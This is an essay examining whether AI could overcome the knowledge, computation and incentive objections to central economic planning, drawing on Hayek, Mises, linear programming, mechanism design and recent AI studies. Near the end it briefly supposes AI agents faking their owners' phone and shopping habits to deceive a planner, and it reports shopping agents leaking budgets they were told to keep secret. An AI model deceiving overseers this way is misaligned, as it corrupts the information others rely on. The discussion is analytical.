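Sandbu's AI could learn from records only about goods that already exist. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a reply to Sandbu from a Dutch pension investor, points out that consumers weren't clamouring for an iPhone in 2006. Apple found out how much demand there was by making one. Cosmos Institute's essay gives the similar example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 even though its surveys kept suggesting that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and decided to go ahead.

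Both examples show that surveys and sales records can miss demand that a new product would reveal. They are weaker evidence that only dispersed entrepreneurs can find that demand, since Morita ran a large company and overruled most of the people in it. An AI that watched people on beaches might have had the same idea, and APG's article itself mentions that AI is solving mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades.

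Martinelli thinks this reply overlooks the difference between agents that can work out how to reach a given goal and "proactive" agents that generate new goals. He argues that markets depend on proactive entrepreneurs and that no AI or public agency can take their place, so planning is impossible in principle and not just difficult in practice. But even if AI never set a goal of its own, people in a planned economy could still submit their ideas to the planner for funding.

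APG raises the harder question of who decides which proposals get money. In a market economy, an inventor rejected by one investor can try another. If a single planner controls all the funding, one mistaken rejection can end a project. The planner could set up rival funds and let each make its own decisions, but it would then give up some of the decisions it was supposed to take over.

Gmeiner and Harper argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation* that markets do well because they correct mistakes quickly. Markets are not especially good at picking winners. The paper reports that around 40 percent of new consumer products fail, and that only half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. But a shop that loses money closes, even if its owner still thinks it was a good idea. A planner would have to build into the plan a rule that ends failing projects just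 as strictly, and apply it to projects that the planner had chosen.

### Does it matter that nobody owns the capital?

Followers of Mises think most of this argument is irrelevant. In his reply to Sandbu, published by the Property and Freedom Society, the economist Saifedean Ammous says socialism's problem is a lack of property rights rather than knowledge, so a better-informed computer cannot fix it. He says this is why Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people while socialism failed in tiny Estonia.

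The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because Amazon, like Walmart, plans inside a market and Soviet planners in Estonia did not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model doesn't answer Ammous's objection to socialism either, since the headquarters in their model is a private owner. If they are right, AI strengthens the case for bigger private firms but doesn't weaken his objection.

China is a better test. Gmeiner and Harper argue that its growth challenges Mises, because its property rights are still weak and state-owned firms remain important. The government let firms sell on the open market once they had met the plan's targets, which gave managers many of an owner's incentives. This suggests that incentives matter more than legal title. But those firms traded at market prices, so China's success does not show that a planner could calculate without markets.

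Lynne Kiesling links Mises's argument to AI more directly in *AI and Economic Calculation*, on her blog Knowledge Problem. She distinguishes computation, which machines do well, from economic calculation, which depends on people's judgements of what they would give up to get something else. A machine has no such preferences, so people have to tell it what matters. That is true, but hired managers also spend other people's money on goals that aren't their own. Her argument shows that a planner would need a continuing supply of human judgements, but not that those judgements have to come from people who own the factories.

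### Which objections would superintelligence remove?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local decision-makers, human or machine, would keep some advantages for a while. Current AI often fails on rare cases where it has little data, while a person can learn from one or two examples. They expect this gap to shrink, and superintelligence would largely close it.

They also point out that signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars has to make some decisions itself because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive, and even a superintelligence could not send them faster than light. Delays matter much less on Earth, where a message can reach the other side of the planet through optical fibre in about a tenth of a second. That is too slow for some drones and financial trades, but fast enough for ordering cotton.

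A superintelligent planner could process far more information than any headquarters can today. But unless it was the only superintelligence, firms and households would also be using the technology, making the economy more complicated to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly argue that contracts would stay incomplete, partly because machines would multiply the situations a contract has to cover. In their formula, a rise in K does little for the centre if N rises just as fast. The planner's performance should also be compared with that of a market full of equally intelligent firms, rather than with today's markets.

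Missing observations are a different kind of problem. If a woman buys a shirt for $7.50, her purchase doesn't show whether she would have paid $8 or $80. A superintelligence could make an excellent guess from the rest of her behaviour, but to be sure, it would have to offer her a shirt at another price and see whether she buys it. She may not know the answer herself until then. Similarly, a superintelligent planner might propose fewer products that fail than Sony or Apple, but it would still have to put some products in shops to find out which ones fail.

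Mises's objection would also still apply, because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the planner is. A superintelligent planner could try to answer it by giving many AI systems separate property and letting them bid against one another, but it would then be running a market.

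## Could a computer solve the allocation problem?

Even with every fact that Hayek thought nobody could collect, a planner would still have to turn those facts into a plan, and estimates of how long that would take vary enormously. Lange thought a computer could solve the equations in under a second. Paul Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* repeats a Soviet economist's view that the whole population of the world would need millions of years to solve the equations for a plan of Ukraine alone. The estimates differ partly because people have different calculations in mind, some far easier than others.

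### Adding up the inputs

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. It calculates how much each industry must produce to supply final users with a given set of goods. Total production has to exceed what final users receive because industries also use one another's goods.

Suppose an economy makes only steel and electricity. Each unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 units of electricity to make. Each unit of electricity takes 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of electricity. Final users want 60 units of steel and 30 of electricity. If S and E are the total outputs, then

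S = 0.2S + 0.3E + 60

E = 0.4S + 0.1E + 30

The answer is to produce 105 units of steel and 80 of electricity. Steelworks use 21 units of the steel and power stations use 24, which leaves the 60 that final users want. Steelworks use 42 units of the electricity and power stations use 8, which leaves 30 for final users.

For an economy with millions of products, a computer can find the answer by repeated correction. It starts with final demand, adds the inputs needed to meet that demand, then adds the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on.

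| Round | Steel | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand only | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 68.1 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 102.1 | 77.0 |
| Exact answer | 105 | 80 |

The remaining gap roughly halves with every round, so after 20 rounds the error is below 0.0001 units. The method fails if making a unit of steel uses up more than a unit of steel, including the steel its suppliers use. The totals would then grow forever, but an industry that wasteful couldn't supply final users under any system.

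*Towards a New Socialism* (Cockshott and Cottrell, 1993) sets out methods for planning a complex economy in detail. In related work, Cockshott and Cottrell considered an economy with ten million products, each with its own equation, and a computer that could do a billion calculations a second. Eliminating the unknowns one at a time, as pupils do at school, would take about a billion trillion steps, or more than 30,000 years on that computer. But most products have few direct inputs, so it is much faster to start with estimates and correct them in rounds. If each product has 100 direct inputs, one round takes a billion multiplications, and 20 rounds take about 20 seconds.

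Cockshott and Cottrell noted that by 2021 the fastest machines were about 100 million times faster than their 1993 benchmark. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the TOP500 ranking in November 2025, performed about 1.8 billion billion calculations a second. At that speed, even the schoolroom method would take about ten minutes.

An ordinary computer is enough for smaller plans. Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, found it trivial to plan for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods on standard hardware. The planner recalculates every night, and factories can report that their input needs per unit change as output rises. Samothrakis wants to guarantee people necessities, not to replace the market, and assumes that everyone cooperates.

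Cockshott and Cottrell are therefore right that a computer can do this calculation. Shalizi (2012), a statistician who calls himself a market socialist, objected in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that the hard part comes before it, when the planner decides how much of everything to make and which method to use. For the mountain railway, input-output analysis can total the steel and labour for either route, but it can't determine which one to build.

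### Choosing what to make and how

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked on this kind of choice for a plywood trust that needed to divide its work among its machines. His approach, now known as linear programming, finds the plan that scores highest on a stated goal without using more of any resource than is available. "Linear" means that doubling an activity doubles both its inputs and its output.

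Suppose a workshop can make shirts and boxes of bandages, and a planner has given each a value in points:

| | One shirt | One box of bandages | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2 kg | 1 kg | 100 kg |
| Labour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 70 hours |
| Value | 5 points | 3 points | |

If the workshop makes only shirts, it runs out of cotton after 50 and scores 250 points. If it makes only bandages, it runs out of labour after 70 boxes and scores 210. The best plan is 30 shirts and 40 boxes, which uses all the cotton and labour and scores 270.

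With one more kilogram of cotton, the workshop could make 31 shirts and 39 boxes and score 272. The shadow price of cotton is therefore 2 points. With one more hour of labour instead, it could make 29 shirts and 42 boxes and score 271, so the shadow price of labour is 1 point.

These prices let managers judge new ideas without reworking the whole plan. For example, the workshop shouldn't make a towel worth 6 points if it needs 3 kg of cotton and an hour of labour, because those inputs are worth 7 points in other products. But shadow prices hold only over a range. Once the workshop has 140 kg of cotton, it can spend all 70 hours making shirts, so any further cotton is worth nothing.

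The calculation produces the prices of cotton and labour, but the planner has to supply the values of 5 points for a shirt and 3 for bandages. Kantorovich avoided setting such values by fixing the proportions of the goods and maximising the total, but someone still has to choose the proportions.

### How quickly does the problem grow?

Choosing a plan takes much longer than adding up its inputs. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, used the best guarantee then available for interior-point methods, the leading way to solve large linear programming problems. The number of steps is proportional to

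(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε (epsilon) is the error the planner will accept. If m and n grow together, the time grows roughly as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products. Good software on a desktop computer needed a few minutes to solve a problem of that size, but Shalizi generously assumed one second. However, a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planner needs a separate quantity for each place. With only 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and the calculation would take about 1,000 years. The plan also needs dates, because food spoils and coats have to arrive before winter. At the same rate of growth, planning separately for each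 week of the year would multiply the time by about another million.

Two apparent shortcuts don't help much. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because allowing an error of one in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves the number of steps. And a planner who only posts prices, as Lange suggested, still has to find the right ones, which as far as Shalizi knew was as hard as finding the plan.

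Newer solvers have undermined the estimate. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes one called PDLP. Interior-point methods solve a large set of equations at every step, whereas PDLP makes many adjustments that each take little computation. It changes quantities in response to the current shadow prices, then raises the prices of resources the plan overuses and lowers the prices of those it leaves idle. Lange's planning board would have done much the same. PDLP also corrects its adjustments by projecting a step ahead, because otherwise they can circle the answer forever. It has done well in tests, although specialists used to doubt that such methods could give accurate answers.

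Its arithmetic also suits graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. In *D-PDLP*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) split problems across several GPUs and solved standard test problems substantially faster. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) reports solving problems with up to 13.6 billion variables, more than the 12 billion in the problem that Shalizi predicted would take 1,000 years to solve.

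This is strong evidence against Shalizi's timetable, but the solved problems may be easier than a plan for the Soviet economy. The largest had only about three non-zero entries per variable, while a product may need dozens of inputs. Twelve billion variables also cover only how much of each good each place should have, not where to send it from. Covering every route between 1,000 places would take about 12 trillion variables. A planner could leave out most routes, as firms do, but it would need a good way to decide which to omit.

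Shalizi also doubted that dividing the work among many processors would help much, unless an economy split into nearly separate parts. The GPU results suggest he was too pessimistic about this too, though *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* found that passing data between GPUs can cancel the gain in speed.

In his notes on *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated in April 2025), Shalizi still holds that the difficulty of the allocation problem grows faster than the number of variables. That may well be true even though problems with 12 billion variables are now feasible. In 2012 he described the obstacle as one of scale rather than principle, and expected computers to handle larger plans as they improved.

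### Sharing goods among eight billion people

Another dispute concerns how to share finished goods among people with different tastes. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to divide 80,000 goods among six billion people. Cottrell replied that one large machine using a better method would need about five minutes.

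Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, accepted that Engelhardt's method had been inefficient, but argued that Cottrell had changed the problem. Cottrell treated each good separately, whereas a baseball bat is worth more to someone who also has a ball. Cwik and Engelhardt let every good affect the value of every other. They also raised the number of goods to 373 million, a count of the products on Amazon, and the number of consumers to 8.2 billion, including businesses. A machine that does a billion billion calculations a second would need 108,529 years to solve this version of the problem. In a day it could handle only about 59,000 goods.

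The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every good affects the value of every other. For each person, the computer has to calculate how owning a bat changes the value of hundreds of millions of products, including unrelated ones such as shower curtains. If each good affected only 100 others, the same arithmetic would give about 11 days.

Most planners wouldn't attempt this calculation anyway. As Cwik and Engelhardt acknowledge, Cockshott and Cottrell would give people labour tokens to spend on goods at prices that balance supply and demand. Shoppers would then decide for themselves what to buy.

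### When half a plane won't do

Linear programming assumes that a planner can run any activity at any fraction of its full size. Suppose 100 people want to fly from Moscow to Novosibirsk, and the trip is worth $200 to each of them. The plane has 300 seats and costs $30,000 to fly, however many people are on board. A linear programme would schedule a third of a flight, at a cost of $10,000, to provide $20,000 of benefits. In reality the planner has to pay the full $30,000 for those benefits, so it should cancel the flight.

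Fixed costs and indivisible goods make many decisions yes-or-no. There are more than a quadrillion ways to choose which of 50 possible flights to run. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

Solvers often work well in practice because they can rule out many combinations at once. The imaginary plan with fractions of planes also sets a limit on how good any real plan can be. If a solver finds a real plan within 1 percent of that limit, it can stop. Grid operators use methods like this to decide which power stations to start.

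Shadow prices are less helpful here, because knowing the value of one more seat isn't enough to decide whether the flight should run. Markets have trouble with this too. Shalizi points out that high fixed costs tend to produce monopolies and make outcomes depend on which firm happened to grow first.

### Prices that never settle

Lange assumed that his planning board's price adjustments would eventually settle, but in 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf gave an example in which they never would.

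In a version of his example, Anna owns 60 loaves of bread, Ben owns 60 cheeses and Cara owns 60 bottles of wine. Anna wants bread and cheese in equal amounts, Ben wants cheese and wine, and Cara wants wine and bread. If all three goods have the same price, each person sells half of what they own, and supply equals demand.

Suppose the board starts with bread at $2 and cheese and wine at $1 each. Anna's bread is worth $120, so she wants 40 loaves and 40 cheeses. Ben wants 30 cheeses and 30 bottles, and Cara wants 20 bottles and 20 loaves. Demand for bread is exactly 60, so the board doesn't change its price, even though it is too high. Demand for cheese is 70 and demand for wine is 50, so the board raises the price of cheese and lowers the price of wine. Demand for bread then falls below 60, and its price starts to fall. Cheese becomes the expensive good, then wine, then bread again, and the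 prices keep circling.

A computer with all the data could skip the board's procedure and, in this case, work out directly that the three prices should be equal. But no such shortcut is known for economies in general. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that a competitive equilibrium exists under fairly broad conditions, but their proof doesn't give a fast way to find one.

Computer scientists have since shown that the search is, in general, as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Every problem in this class has an answer, and a computer can reach one by following a trail from a known starting point. But the trail may be too long for any computer to finish. Most specialists doubt that there is always a shortcut, though nobody has proved that there isn't.

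The problem is much easier in some economies. If a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another, computers can approximate the equilibrium quickly, and Lange's adjustments also converge on it. Tea and coffee fit this description because people who find tea too expensive may buy more coffee, but Anna's bread and cheese don't, because she buys less bread when cheese becomes expensive.

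Trading in pairs might also avoid the worst of the difficulty. Shalizi cites Robert Axtell's result that such trades can come close to an equilibrium in time that grows only as n², much faster than any centralised method known in 2012. Who ends up better off depends on who trades with whom first, so two identical economies could have different winners. Shalizi notes that this is a market, not a plan. But a planner with all the data could simulate the trades.

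### Valuing a billion bundles

So far we have assumed that the planner already knows everyone's preferences. In 2006 Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal studied how much information people would have to communicate for anyone to find an efficient allocation.

With 30 distinct items, a person could receive any of 1,073,741,823 bundles. A bundle's value may not follow from the values of its items, since a left shoe is worth little without the right one. At one second per bundle, a person would need 34 years to value them all. Nisan and Segal proved that, if preferences can take any form, every procedure that guarantees an efficient allocation has to find a price for each bundle. Even doing better than selling all the items as a single lot can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

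This result limits both markets and planners, because it covers every procedure for getting the information from people. Likewise, as the computer scientist Kamal Jain pointed out, if finding an equilibrium is too hard for any computer, traders can't reliably find it either.

A superintelligence might discover a fast method for PPAD problems, since nobody has proved that none exists. But Nisan and Segal's result is a theorem, so it would still apply to a superintelligence. A superintelligent planner could avoid the long lists only by knowing something about people's preferences in advance, for instance that most people want shoes in pairs.

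But these are worst-case results, and the real economy may be easier to plan. Most people care about few of the possible combinations, and many goods are nearly identical. For identical items, Nisan and Segal found that getting very close to the best allocation takes far less communication than finding it exactly. And to justify replacing a market, a planner only has to improve on the market's result, which is itself an approximation.

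### A simulated contest

The planner that beat simulated markets in Fernández Salguero's invented economies used input-output equations like those for steel and electricity. The arithmetic was easy, and in a separate test with 2,600 sectors, a computer ran 90 rounds of corrections in less than a hundredth of a second.

In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.3072 for the ordinary market and 0.2679 for a "meta-market", which had steadier prices and held more supply in reserve. The planner also did best in 100 further economies, but Fernández Salguero argues that these results do not show that planning is superior.

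The simulations favored the planner in every run, so more runs would not correct the bias. Many market sectors started without a firm and no new firm could enter them, whereas the planner had a target for every sector. The planner also followed a rule that raised essential supplies to at least 94 percent of demand wherever capacity allowed, while the markets had no rationing or emergency purchasing. In a simulated fuel crisis, about 8 percent of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78 percent under the ordinary market. This gap is stronger evidence for a rule protecting essentials than for planning, since governments in market economies can also ration fuel.

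The scoring favoured the planner too. One part of the score measured violations of people's rights, and the program set the planner's violations to zero. Another part compared the planner's total output with final demand, ignoring the output that industries themselves use. If steel output in the earlier example fell from 105 units to 60, this part of the score would still show no shortage, although steelworks and power stations would need some of those 60 units.

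The tests of whether the result would hold elsewhere were also weak. Four of the five economies set aside for a final check were of types that already appeared in the first ten. An automated opponent searched for conditions under which the planner would lose, but it made only 18 attempts for each type of economy. None of the economies used data from a real country.

Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer version in which every system faces the same production network and firms can enter empty sectors. Planners and firms would both have to pay for the information they use, and neither could look directly at the simulation's true data.

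## Would people and firms tell a planner the truth?

A planner has to ask people and firms for information it can't observe, and their answers will depend on how they expect the planner to use them. Suppose a planning office asks each mill how much cotton it needs. If there isn't enough, every mill gets the same percentage of its request. A mill that needs 100 tonnes and expects to receive 80 percent will ask for 125. When the other mills do the same, the office sees a bigger shortage than there is and cuts the percentage, so next year the mills ask for even more.

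More data won't necessarily help. A sensor can count the bales of cotton in a warehouse, but the planner also needs to know how much output a mill would lose with fewer of them, and a mill that could easily manage has no reason to admit it. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) finds that ignoring strategic reports does a planner the most harm when supplies are moderately tight. Mills don't need to exaggerate when cotton is plentiful, and they gain little by exaggerating when there is hardly any.

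### Rules that reward honesty

Economists in the 1930s had no good way to analyse this problem. Myerson (2007) points out in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that they could show that free markets allocate resources efficiently under some conditions, but not that a command economy would do worse. The economist Leonid Hurwicz found a way to compare the two. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. An auction, a stock exchange and Gosplan all fit this definition. In 1972 he added the idea that a mechanism can be incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best by reporting truthfully. Mechanism design is the study of what such rules can achieve.

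Hurwicz also proved that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can at once make honesty everyone's best policy, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and always reach a Pareto efficient outcome (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007).

More elaborate rules cannot escape such limits. This follows from the revelation principle, which several economists discovered independently in the 1970s. Suppose that under some set of rules every mill does best by asking for a quarter more cotton than it needs. A mediator could ask the mills for their true needs, add a quarter to each figure, and then apply the same rules. The mills would have no reason to lie, because the mediator already exaggerates for them by the best amount. So a scheme that gives people no reason to lie can match whatever any other institution achieves with people who act in their own interest.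 To prove that no institution can achieve a goal, economists only have to check schemes of this kind.

The best-known honest scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Suppose a planner has two cranes to lend for a day and three firms want them:

| | Gain from one crane | Gain from two cranes |
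|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | $0 | $10,000 |
| Bridge builder | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Hospital builder | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The planner should lend one crane each to the bridge builder and the hospital builder, for a total gain of $13,000. Without the bridge builder, the other two firms could have gained $10,000, because the shipyard would have taken both cranes. With the bridge builder, they gain only the hospital builder's $6,000, so the bridge builder pays the $4,000 difference. By the same reasoning, the hospital builder pays $3,000.

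The bridge builder does best by reporting its true gain, whatever the others report, because its report affects whether it gets a crane but not the price it pays. If it claims a gain of $20,000, it still pays $4,000. If it claims less than $4,000, it goes without a crane that is worth $7,000 to it.

Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* explains why people rarely use the general version of this scheme. One reason is collusion. Suppose the cranes are really worth only $4,000 and $3,000 to the two builders, so the shipyard should get both. If each builder claims a gain of $10,000, they both win and neither pays anything, because the others would gain no more if either builder were absent. A single firm could do the same by registering under two names. This works because one crane alone is useless to the shipyard. If the shipyard gained $5,000 from each crane separately,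 each builder would have to pay $5,000, which is more than its crane is worth to it. But many goods in an economy are useful only in combination.

The scheme also loses money when a planner handles trades between buyers and sellers. Suppose a buyer would pay $12 for a shirt, a tailor would accept $3, and they can trade only with each other. Under VCG, the buyer pays $3 and the tailor receives $12, so the planner must cover the $9 difference. Vickrey noticed this problem in his original paper. Switching to another scheme that makes honesty the best strategy won't fix it, because under weak assumptions VCG is the only such scheme that always allocates goods efficiently and charges losers nothing.

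A planner who abolished money, as Neurath proposed, would find it harder to get people to tell the truth because it could not use payments to encourage honesty. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if there are at least three possible outcomes and people's preferences can take any form, only a dictatorship, where one person's preferences decide everything, ensures that nobody can gain by lying.

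### Why some good trades fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no set of rules can solve the shirt problem in general. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item. The two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. If either side can walk away and nobody subsidises the deal, no rules can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

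In the standard example, the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever v exceeded c, they would trade half the time and gain a combined 1/3 on average when they did, so the expected gain would be 1/6.

But a keen buyer can pretend to be reluctant, so an honest scheme has to leave keen buyers some of the gain, and likewise for sellers with low costs. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula implies that the scheme can collect at most 2v − 1 from buyers, averaged over all trades, and has to pay sellers at least 2c. To pay for itself, it therefore needs

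average of (v − c) ≥ 1/2

across the trades that go ahead. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average would be only 1/3, so the scheme has to block the trades with the smallest gains. If it allows a trade only when v − c is at least k, the average gain per trade is 1/3 + 2k/3. This reaches 1/2 when k is 1/4.

The buyer and seller then trade with probability 9/32 and gain 1/2 on average when they do. The expected gain is 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 they would expect if every worthwhile trade took place. The scheme blocks the 44 percent of worthwhile trades with the smallest gains.

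Ordinary haggling can do equally well. Suppose both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A buyer who values an item at $60 out of a possible $100 would sensibly offer $48.33, while a seller with a cost of $40 would ask for $51.67. They fail to trade, though a trade would have gained them $20 between them. Even so, bidding this way achieves the full 9/64 on average. A planning board that simply posted a price of $50, as Lange's might, would capture 75 percent of the possible gains. McAfee (2007) proved in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can capture at least half of the gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

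A superintelligent designer couldn't beat 9/64 in this example, because the proof covers all possible rules. But private traders face the same limit, which *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) describes as a fundamental transaction cost of the kind Coase wrote about. So the theorem by itself is no reason to prefer markets to planning.

The more buyers and sellers a market has, the less each gains by misstating the price they would accept or pay. A baker who asks too much, for example, loses customers to other bakers. The problem remains for goods with few buyers and sellers, such as a specialised machine.

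A state has a different advantage, because it can stop people from opting out. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a scheme that is fully efficient and pays for itself if everyone has to take part. Compulsion matters most for public goods such as drainage, where people are more tempted to understate their benefit as more people share the cost. The Royal Swedish Academy suggests that English villages drained their marshes earlier than French ones partly because French villages required unanimous consent. But a compulsory scheme can leave some people worse off than if they could have refused.

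### Managers and their targets

Planners also need people to work carefully when nobody is watching. In an example from Myerson's lecture, a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. A careful manager succeeds half the time, so the project is worth 20 on average. A manager who diverts resources secretly gains 30 but succeeds only a quarter of the time. If the manager has no wealth to lose, the state has to offer a bonus of 120 for success to make careful work worthwhile. The bonus costs 60 on average, so the state loses an average of 40 on the project. The state breaks even only if the manager can stake 40 of their own money.

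This supports Mises's complaint about managers who risk nothing of their own, but AI could weaken it by making misconduct harder to hide. If better monitoring cut the secret gain from 30 to 10, a bonus of 40 would be enough, and the state would break even with a manager who owned nothing. Myerson also found that state ownership can make managers more honest about their projects. A manager who earns nothing extra from running a project has no reason to hide that it will probably fail.

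Planners have often relied on targets instead, which creates other problems. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people understated their ownership by 16 percent to seem poorer. Soviet managers had a similar motive to exaggerate output. *Forging Success*, a study of their accounting fraud from 1943 to 1962, quotes a speaker who called false entries "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring, with few criminal penalties.

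The ratchet effect discourages even honest managers from producing as much as they can. According to *Ratchet Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, Soviet managers received a bonus of 40 to 60 percent of their monthly salary for meeting the plan, and more for exceeding it, but planners based the next target on how far managers had exceeded the last one. If a manager has a target of 100 tonnes and produces 110, he earns a little more this year but may face a target of 110 next year, when one broken machine could cost him the whole bonus. He might sensibly stop at 101, even though his factory could produce 110. Weitzman (1980) modelled this trade-off in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*.

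The economist David Granick argued in 1980 that the statistics showed no such ratchet. In response, *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* presented East German data showing that planners did adjust targets partly based on performance. This is good evidence that planners used the ratchet, but it doesn't show how much output managers held back.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a third problem, the soft budget constraint. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses has little reason to avoid them. Kornai and Ágnes Matits studied the accounts of Hungarian state firms from the 1970s and early 1980s. They found that the state moved so much money from profitable firms to unprofitable ones that a firm's own results had little effect on what it kept. Market economies have this problem too. The US government rescued the carmaker Chrysler with loan guarantees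 in 1980 and rescued it again in 2009.

These last two problems are about keeping promises, so more intelligence doesn't solve them. A planner has to ignore what it learns about a factory from a good year to avoid the ratchet. It also has to close a failing mill to avoid soft budgets, even when a rescue would do more good at that point. A planner that works out a new best plan every night, like the one Samothrakis proposed, would have an especially strong incentive to break such promises. An AI could keep them more reliably than a politician if nobody had the power to override it, but then nobody could correct its mistakes.

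### Could AI infer what people won't say?

A planner might avoid many of these problems by estimating people's preferences from their behaviour, and the estimates wouldn't need to be exact. If an AI knew that a buyer valued an item between $60 and $70 and that the seller's cost was between $30 and $40, it could propose a price of $50 and both would always accept. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies only where the two ranges overlap. If both valuations were between $60 and $70, a missed trade would lose at most $10 in combined gains.

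A planner can also use what people know about one another. Cremer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that when bidders have information about each other, a seller can often earn as much as if it knew what everyone would pay. Suppose two neighbouring mills each have a high or low need for cotton, and their needs match 80 percent of the time. The planner adds a bet for any mill that reports a low need. The mill receives $1 if its neighbour also reports a low need and pays $4 if the neighbour reports a high one. On average, an honest mill breaks even, while a mill hiding a high need loses $3. If a mill would gain $30 by lying, the planner can deter it by raising the stakes to slightly more than $10 and $40.

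The stakes grow quickly as the link between the mills' needs weakens. If their needs matched only 51 percent of the time, the planner would need stakes of more than $735 and $765 to deter the same lie. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) notes that the result fails if bidders dislike risk or cannot pay large losses. Laohakunakorn points out in a thesis on auctions that the result also assumes bidders can't learn more about each other. AI would help the planner estimate how closely the mills' needs are linked, but it would also help the mills investigate their neighbours before betting.

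Current systems predict individuals unevenly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and 0.734 with no information about them. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.20.

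*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports much better results using data from a long-running German survey, with a best accuracy of 78.8 percent and a best correlation of 0.59. But the test questions came from the same survey as the training data, which probably made them easier to predict than those in the new studies that Peng and colleagues used.

Both studies mainly predicted survey answers, but a planner needs to know what people would give up for a product. In earlier research reviewed by Kinzinger and Hartmann, a general-purpose model's estimates of what people would pay were often inaccurate until researchers trained it on real people's choices in the same product category. Newer models may need less of this training, but for now the evidence suggests that a planner could forecast a group's demand more reliably than it could estimate how much each person values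 a good.

### What happens once people know?

People might also change their behaviour if they knew a planner was using it to decide what they got. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in Kenya with 1,557 people and an app that recorded how they used their phones. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants knew the rule behind the guesses, standard methods' predictions became about 23 percent worse. A method that allowed for how easily people could change each habit reduced this drop in accuracy to about 8 percent. For instance, it gave less weight to outgoing text messages because people can easily send more of them.

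So a planner that expects gaming can make it much less damaging. But the participants could win only a small reward. People would try harder if their phone use affected their housing, and they could hire AI agents to fake it for them. An agent could send text messages or browse cheap shops all day at almost no cost, which might make it easy to fake habits that are hard for a person to fake alone.

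AI agents can also reveal their owners' secrets. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had AI agents shop for headphones for imaginary customers with budgets from $50 to $500. Some agents received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often. Another AI then read the agents' conversations with a seller and estimated each customer's budget. On average, its estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the budget, though they were still off by $48. When the agents instead received a budget and instructions to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. Because the customers were fictional, the experiment doesn't show that AI can estimate real shoppers' budgets this well, but it does suggest that owners could protect themselves by telling their agents less.

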